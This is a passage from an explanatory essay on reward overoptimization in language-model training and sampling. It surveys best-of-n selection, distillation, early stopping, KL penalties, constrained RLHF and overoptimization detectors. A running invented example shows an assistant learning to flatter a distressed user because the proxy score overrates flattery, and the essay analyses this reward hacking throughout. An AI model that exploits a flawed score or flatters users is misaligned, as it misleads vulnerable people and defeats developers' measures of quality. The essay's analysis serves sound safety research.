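In the example of the distressed user, the answer would be four. The same approach can tune a gentler selector, soft best-of-n, which draws n replies and picks one at random with probability proportional to e<sup>λr</sup>, where r is the proxy score. When λ is zero, each reply is equally likely to be picked, and when λ is very large, the selector almost always picks the highest-scoring reply.

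Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on replies from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and used a larger reward model to supply the true scores. When the true score rose and then fell, tuning n or λ found the peak. In some cases the proxy disagreed with the true score from the start, and the best setting was to make no selection.

HedgeTune's weakness is that it needs true scores, and developers use a proxy because they lack them. Getting true scores for a small calibration sample is easier than getting them for every reply, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could provide them. But if that model also overrates flattery, HedgeTune's recommended number of draws will be too high.

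### Distrusting unusual replies

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a method that doesn't need true scores for calibration. Reward models are most reliable on the kinds of reply they saw in training, and a larger n turns up more unusual ones. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical replies. When its prediction is badly wrong, the reply is probably unusual, so the selector subtracts a penalty from the score:

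cautious score = proxy score − λ · prediction error

The selector still picks the highest score, but an unfamiliar reply has to score much higher than a familiar one to be chosen. Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three sets of reasoning problems: GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

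| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty raised peak accuracy and removed most of the later decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as improving steadily with n, but in their figures it falls 1.5 points from its peak. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem very high, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom of a thousand replies.

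The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. On the other two sets, the best selector chose the most familiar reply without using the reward model. This suggests the reward model was of little use there, at least for choosing among hundreds of replies, and adding caution couldn't fully fix it.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on problems with a correct answer. The method would help the distressed user if the predictor treated flattery as unusual. It might if only one reply in seventy were flattering, but flattery can consist of ordinary sentences, and an assistant that often flatters would give the predictor plenty of flattery to train on. An excellent reply can also be unusual, and caution would then lower its score.

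### Thresholds on some criteria only

Like the engineers who choose the most accurate classifier within set limits, a deployed system can maximize one quality of its replies and require only a minimum of the others. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this with a system called SITAlign, which it presents as a form of Simon's satisficing. SITAlign acts while the model is writing. At each step, it takes ten likely candidates for the next word-piece and estimates how a finished reply would score on each quality if it continued from there. It then adjusts their probabilities to solve

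maximize E[Q<sub>1</sub>] − β · KL, subject to E[Q<sub>2</sub>] ≥ b

where Q<sub>1</sub> is the expected final score for the main quality, Q<sub>2</sub> is the expected score for the secondary one, and b is the threshold.

To justify using a threshold, the researchers sampled replies to risky prompts and grouped them by harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so there seemed little reason to push for a higher score. They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the qualities, again using GPT-4 as the judge. With helpfulness as the main quality and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was higher by 22.3%. With a threshold on humour instead, the margin was about 10%. The other method did better on the secondary qualities, as expected, because it kept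 pushing them up.

SITAlign satisfices only on the secondary quality. It still maximizes helpfulness, limited by the KL penalty. The harmlessness score has to reach the threshold b only on average over the possible next word-pieces, so a very harmless continuation can make up for a harmful one. A first-acceptable selector checks each finished reply separately, so one reply's score can't make up for another's.

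The paper leaves the question of whether this approach reduces overoptimization to future research. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from robotics. It studies a model that controls a robot arm in simulation. The model proposes several short sequences of movements, and a second simulation predicts the results and scores them for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the predictions.

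One version of their selector discarded every action it predicted to be unsafe, then chose the one with the most predicted progress from the rest. This sets a threshold on one quality and then maximizes another. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions in which the selector chose an action that was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. The researchers excluded decisions in which no candidate passed the safety check. That happens less often with more candidates, so there were probably more decisions to count, which may explain part of the increase.

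Still, there is good reason to expect such an increase. Some actions pass the check only because the prediction is wrong, and a dangerous shortcut can also make fast progress. Maximizing progress therefore tends to select these errors, and does so more reliably with more candidates. First-acceptable sampling would also let some errors through, but only in proportion to their share of the passing actions, however long it could search. The danger of combining a threshold with a maximizer therefore depends on whether the replies that wrongly pass the threshold also score well on the quality being maximized. For harmful requests to an assistant, they often would, because a harmful answer that wrongly passes the check may look very helpful.

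Across all 60 tasks in the robot study, selection still helped even though the predictions were faulty. Choosing among 75 candidates instead of using a single one raised the share of attempts that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. Perfect predictions would have raised it to 49.8%. Results got worse for some groups of tasks. In one group that involved working near people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

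### Training the selector into the weights

Best-of-n uses a lot of compute because the system generates n replies and discards all but one. To avoid this, Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND (best-of-n distillation), which trains a policy until a single draw from it has approximately the same distribution as the best of n draws from the original model.

BOND combines two natural ways to do this. In the first, the developers run best-of-n and train the policy to imitate the winning replies. This teaches the policy to cover all the winners but can spread its probability too widely. In the second, they let the policy write its own replies and reward each one according to how many of the original model's replies it beats, which can make the policy too narrow. In an experiment on summarizing news articles with n = 8, a mixture of the two brought the policy closer to the target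 than either did alone when both kinds of error were counted.

Sessa and colleagues use their formula for the best-of-n distribution to show that this distribution is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective of the kind used to train assistants. The penalty coefficient is β = 1/(n − 1), so drawing more replies is equivalent to training with a weaker penalty. The reward is the logarithm of p<sub>≤</sub>(y), the share of the original model's replies that score no higher than y, plus a small correction. The logarithm penalizes bad replies heavily and adds little reward for improving on good ones, so Sessa and colleagues suspect that this objective resists reward hacking better than the usual one. It still wouldn't prevent the damage in the example, where best-of-16 returns flattery in a fifth of conversations.

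Distillation can be repeated. If each of n replies is already the best of n, the best of them is the best of n<sup>2</sup>. BOND uses this by repeatedly distilling best-of-n with a small n, each time starting from the improved policy. Ten exact rounds with n = 2 would be equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 replies from the original model. The same arithmetic applies if one team distils a selector into an assistant and another team adds a new selector when it deploys the model. Distilling best-of-16 into the policy that flatters 1.4% of the time raises that rate to 20%. Adding a second best-of-16 selector raises it to 97%, because the two together choose the best of 256.

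BOND is one of several such methods. Khalaf and colleagues list others, including the one Meta used for its Llama 2 models.

Distillation shows that whether a policy searches is separate from how strongly its outputs are optimized, though Millidge's distinction between explicit and amortized optimization can seem to join the two. The system with a selector is an explicit optimizer because it scores sixteen replies and picks the highest-scoring one, while the distilled policy is amortized because it writes a single reply without comparing it to others. If the distillation is exact, both flatter the distressed user 20% of the time, and both are equally far from the policy they started from. So a policy that does no search may still produce strongly optimized outputs, because someone may have done the search many times in advance and trained the results into the weights.

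The user sees a single reply from either system and can't tell from it which one is in use. The systems behave differently when the score changes or the conversation is unfamiliar. If the developers correct the score so that flattery ranks last, the selector immediately stops returning flattery unless all sixteen draws are flattery, but the distilled policy continues to flatter until someone retrains it. In a conversation unlike any in the distillation data, the selector still returns the highest-scoring of its sixteen draws, even if that draw exploits a flaw in the score that no one has encountered before. The distilled policy's reply depends on how its training generalizes.

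## Stopping training early as bounded optimization

Each training step applies more optimization, just as each extra draw does for a selector. Developers who worry about overoptimization can therefore train for less time. This saves computation and doesn't require a penalty or a cap on the score.

Not every team that stops training early is satisficing. A team that stops once the average score reaches 0.6 follows Simon's rule. A team that stops after a fixed number of steps is keeping to a budget. A team that measures the real quality of the replies and stops when it begins to fall is maximizing, even if the run ends early, because it is looking for the best version.

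### How benefit rises and falls during a run

For a single choice among whole replies, one can write down the policy at every moment of an idealized run. The run uses natural policy gradient, which at each step raises the average score as fast as possible for a given change in the policy's probabilities. (The plain method does the same for a given change in the weights.) With very small steps, the log odds of reply a over reply b grow at the rate r(a) − r(b). After training for a time t, the policy is

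π<sub>t</sub>(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z

This is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/t. An unpenalized run that stops at t = 10 ends with exactly the policy that a run with β = 0.1 converges to. Real training only approximates this. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for training assistants, approximates natural policy gradient if it penalizes the KL divergence of each step.

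The figures below come from applying the formula, with the uncapped score, to the invented example of the distressed user. They are not experimental results.

| Training time t | Brush-offs | Flattery | Average proxy score | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 13% | 2% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 2% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
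| 20 | under 0.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The proxy score keeps rising, but true benefit peaks near t = 6 and ends up lower than before training. The early steps help because they mostly remove brush-offs. Plain help scores 0.5 more than a brush-off, so the odds of plain help over a brush-off grow as e<sup>0.5t</sup>. Flattery scores only 0.25 more than plain help, so the odds of flattery over plain help grow more slowly, as e<sup>0.25t</sup>. By t = 6 few brush-offs are left, and flattery is still growing. Early stopping works here because the assistant learns to avoid brush-offs faster than it learns to flatter. It would work much less well if flattery scored far above plain help and brush-offs only slightly below it.

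A team that stopped at an average score of 0.6 would stop at t = 0.5, with a quarter of the replies still brush-offs. The best threshold would be about 0.74, but the team couldn't identify it from the proxy score alone. Setting the threshold too high is also worse than setting it too low. A threshold 10% too low stops the run at t = 2, where true benefit is 0.65, while one 10% too high stops it at about t = 16, where true benefit is 0.58.

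### Stopping compared with a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found something close to this equivalence in language models. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting policy stayed the same, even with no penalty. The penalty made the score level off earlier, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping".

The equivalence wasn't complete. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues therefore used no penalty in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm, PPO. PPO also discourages the policy from moving away from its recent versions, which may have partly served the same purpose as the penalty.

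*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in "direct alignment" methods, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long replies changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

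The link between stopping and penalizing also predates language models and applies beyond them. The idealized run above is an example of mirror descent, a family of optimization methods. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) proves that, for data-fitting problems, a run stopped at a suitable time has almost the same error guarantees as a fit constrained to stay within a set distance of the starting point. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), a few steps of mirror descent came much closer to the ideal Bayesian estimate than a run to convergence.

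Plain policy gradient can depart entirely from the path shown in the table. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the simplest such method, starting from a model that already gives the highest-scoring reply fairly often. The paper proves that this reply can become exponentially rare while the average score keeps rising, because training first shifts probability to more common replies that score nearly as well. It calls this coverage collapse. A KL penalty weak enough to let the policy improve substantially doesn't prevent it. In one of the paper's simulations, the best reply scored 1 and started with a probability of one in sixteen, while another scored 0.8 and started at one in three. The average score took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

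Huang and colleagues treat coverage collapse as a failure because they assume the score is right. For the distressed user, the highest-scoring reply is flattery, so a collapse would help while it lasted. With exact plain gradients, flattery becomes slightly rarer at the start of training. A team that checked the model at that point might conclude that training longer was safe, although flattery would eventually become the dominant reply.

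The formula also describes only single replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats whole conversations, and its exponent contains an estimate of the total reward still to come after a reply. That estimate changes as the policy changes, so stopping at time t no longer corresponds to optimizing a fixed score with a fixed penalty.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

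Developers who can't measure true benefit may still be able to estimate how wrong their proxy could be. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) turn such an estimate into a rule for when to stop training. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their argument is geometrical. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action a in each state s, with later steps counting for less:

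η<sup>π</sup>(s, a) = Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> P(s<sub>t</sub> = s, a<sub>t</sub> = a)

The policy's expected return J is the dot product of η<sup>π</sup> and the list of rewards R. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid with a deterministic policy at each corner. For the distressed user, the occupancy measure is the four probabilities, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with one kind of reply at each corner.

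A reward function is a direction in this space. Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the proxy and true rewards that no choice of policy could affect, then measure their disagreement by the angle between the two directions. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose training follows the steepest path up the proxy. At first it moves straight in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid and follows whatever direction along it raises the proxy fastest. The true reward may fall in this new direction. In the tetrahedron, the path turns when it reaches the face with no brush-offs, and then heads towards flattery. With each turn the path points further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in true reward becomes more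 likely as training goes on.

The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Once these two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, at least one possible true reward is falling. That happens when the cosine drops below sin θ, so the rule is to stop at the first policy π<sub>i</sub> for which

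(J(π<sub>i+1</sub>) − J(π<sub>i</sub>)) / ‖η<sup>π<sub>i+1</sub></sup> − η<sup>π<sub>i</sub></sup>‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR‖

Here J is the expected proxy return, and MR is the proxy reward without the part that policies can't affect. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, apparently by mistake.) If θ is an upper limit on the angle, the true reward can't fall before the run stops. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily during training, no other stopping point on the run has a better worst case.

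Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, a cliff walk and randomly generated ones. They varied the environment, the true reward and the proxy to obtain 30,400 cases. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased, but it never fell when the stopping rule was used.

Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops training as soon as a single possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would still be rising. The distressed user is an extreme case. The proxy score and the true benefit are about 78 degrees apart, so developers who knew this and applied the rule to the run in the table would have to stop before the first step and give up the whole rise from 0.56 to 0.70. They would keep training until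 t = 6 only if they wrongly believed that the angle was no more than about 28 degrees.

If the estimate of the angle θ is too low, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from the amount of data behind the proxy. Occupancy measures are also hard to compute in large environments, and a language model's environment is enormous because it has so many possible replies. Karwowski and colleagues propose using the rule to tell when training needs more information about the true objective, which seems more practical than using it to end training permanently.

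### Training towards a target and staying there

Choosing when to stop is harder when the reward combines several scores, because each may go wrong at a different point in the run. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses thresholds during training instead. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training on a reward fitted to human judgments.

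"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday dialogues, using two scores as rewards. One score measured how closely the model's line matched the human-written one in wording, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation averaged several measures of the text's quality and diversity. As either score rose, this evaluation improved and then declined. The paper calls the score at which the decline begins the "proxy point". Because the two scores were correlated, the best combination of scores differed from the proxy points found for each score alone.

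They compared four ways of using these levels as targets:

| Method | What training aims for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Any policy whose scores hit the targets | Worse than the two best methods |
| All-PPO | The highest combined score, with no score above its target | Less stable, and worse than the two best methods |
| μ-PPO | The policy closest to the original whose scores reach at least the targets | Among the two best, though one score overshot |
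| ξ-PPO | The policy closest to the original whose scores equal the targets | Slightly better than μ-PPO at the end |

PPO-SAT comes nearest to pure satisficing, because every policy that hits its targets counts as equally acceptable. Many policies may hit them, and the targets alone give no basis for choosing one. The two best methods favor the policy that has moved least from the original. PPO-SAT also needed fixed weights for its two scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that preference.

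The other three methods adjust the weight of each score during training. For targets that act as minimums, they look for a solution to

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>μ ≥ 0</sub> v<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

where v<sub>0</sub> is the main objective, v<sub>i</sub> is the policy's average on score i, θ<sub>i</sub> is that score's target (no longer an angle), and μ<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The weight grows while the score is too low and shrinks once it is high enough. ξ-PPO also allows negative weights, so training actively lowers a score that has overshot. The run can then continue without climbing, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO.

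However, the results depended on setting the targets correctly. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score improve faster at first but level off at a lower value, and raising them by 10% led to overoptimization. The researchers needed the evaluation to find the targets, but it stands in for information that developers usually lack. They also tested only one small model on one kind of dialogue.

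Other papers examine the method's mechanics. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied it to a reward model based on a language model and found that the weights responded too slowly, staying high after the score had reached its target. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the guarantees for methods of this type hold only for an average over successive policies, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not useful. It replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable weights and aims to prove convergence for the final policy.

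### Noticing when quality turns

Asking people to rate the model throughout training is the most direct way to find the turning point, but it is expensive. Recent methods use cheaper signs.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict human preferences, then compare its internal representations of replies from before and after reinforcement learning. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, replies that exploited the reward model appeared as outliers. The researchers use the share of replies that lie improbably far from the original ones as a warning signal. The cut-off can be, for example, a probability below 1%. Developers can stop the run when this share rises.

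The policy's own activations may also help detect overoptimization. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy's activations for eight overoptimized replies differed clearly from those for eight normal ones. But sixteen replies is a very small sample, and the policy's activations for the same reply also changed between training steps.

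Such signs work best when overoptimized replies look strange. Flattery occurs in one reply in a hundred under the reference policy, so a detector trained to flag departures from that policy may classify each flattering reply as normal and fail to detect that flattery is now five times as common.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the evaluation score instead. Its program monitors many training runs on shared computers, stops any run whose evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps that run's best checkpoint. In the main test, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point in training stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on the training loss, the quantity the algorithm reduces, caught only 38% of the overoptimizing runs.

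These results come from simulated training runs. Zhang and colleagues wrote the training curves and made the evaluation scores peak and then decline in 60% of the RLHF runs, so the program was tested on a pattern they had built in. Real evaluation scores can rise again after two declines. A real evaluation can also have the same errors as the reward model. If both overrate flattery, for example, the evaluation score will keep rising with the reward, and the program won't stop the run.

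Even if EvalStop works as intended, it isn't a satisficer, because it has to train past the best version of a model to identify it. Simon's house seller could not have used this rule because he couldn't return to a buyer he had refused, whereas developers can save every version of a model.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

When a team accepts a version of the model, the weights stop changing. Accepting it doesn't change the policy, so it can't teach the policy to settle for a good enough score. If training has already produced a policy that pursues a high score, the policy will still pursue one after training stops.

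On the behavioural view, the stopped policy isn't a satisficer either, because it favours higher-scoring replies among the acceptable ones. At t = 6, the odds of flattery over plain help have risen from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 11, and very attentive help has also gained on plain help. The policy behaves like a partly trained maximizer. Training with a capped reward and the same KL penalty would have left those odds unchanged. If best-of-16 sampling then picked replies by the uncapped score, it would return flattery 56% of the time from the policy stopped at t = 6, compared with 20% from the policy trained on the capped reward.

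A threshold on the average score can also hide very bad treatment of some people. A team would stop at 0.6 even if the assistant still brushed off one distressed user in five. Safe RLHF, which trains for helpfulness while limiting harm, has the same weakness because its limit applies to expected harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of harm as well as its average. Developers who stop early could likewise require a minimum score for each kind of conversation.

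If a second run starts from the stopped policy with the same uncapped score, it continues the optimization, and its training time adds to that of the first. A KL penalty gives no lasting protection if the developers measure it from the latest model each time. Three rounds with β = 1/6, each starting from the result of the one before, are equivalent to a single run of t = 18. True benefit is then 0.53, lower than before any training, even though each round stopped at a sensible distance from its starting point.

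Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of reset because it lets the policy keep improving while the strong penalty makes each round easier to solve. In their simulation, resetting the reference after every ten steps brought the average score to 0.99 in 520 steps instead of 7,364. They cite DeepSeek's training as an example of resets in practice. A developer who trusts the score needs far fewer training steps, but one who relied on the penalty to keep the assistant near its original behaviour loses that limit.

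Choosing a checkpoint adds more optimization. Developers usually save many versions and release one, and choosing the version with the best proxy score is best-of-n applied to models instead of replies. In the run in the table, this would select the last version, because the proxy score never falls. Choosing by proxy score can also do harm across separate runs. If one run in twenty settles on flattery, and flattering models score highest, a team that trains twenty models and releases the top scorer has a 64% chance of releasing a flattering model. Choosing by an independent measure of benefit is safer, but the more versions the team compares, the more likely the winner was chosen because of errors in that measure.

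People make all of these decisions, and they are part of the training process and often want high scores. Researchers who develop training methods try to get higher scores with less data and computing power, and on a wider range of tasks. They can compare algorithms, adjust settings and discard disappointing runs, which makes them optimizers even when the policy has no goal. A researcher who only needs a model to study can stop when it is good enough, but a company whose competitor has just published a higher score has a reason to raise its threshold and train again.
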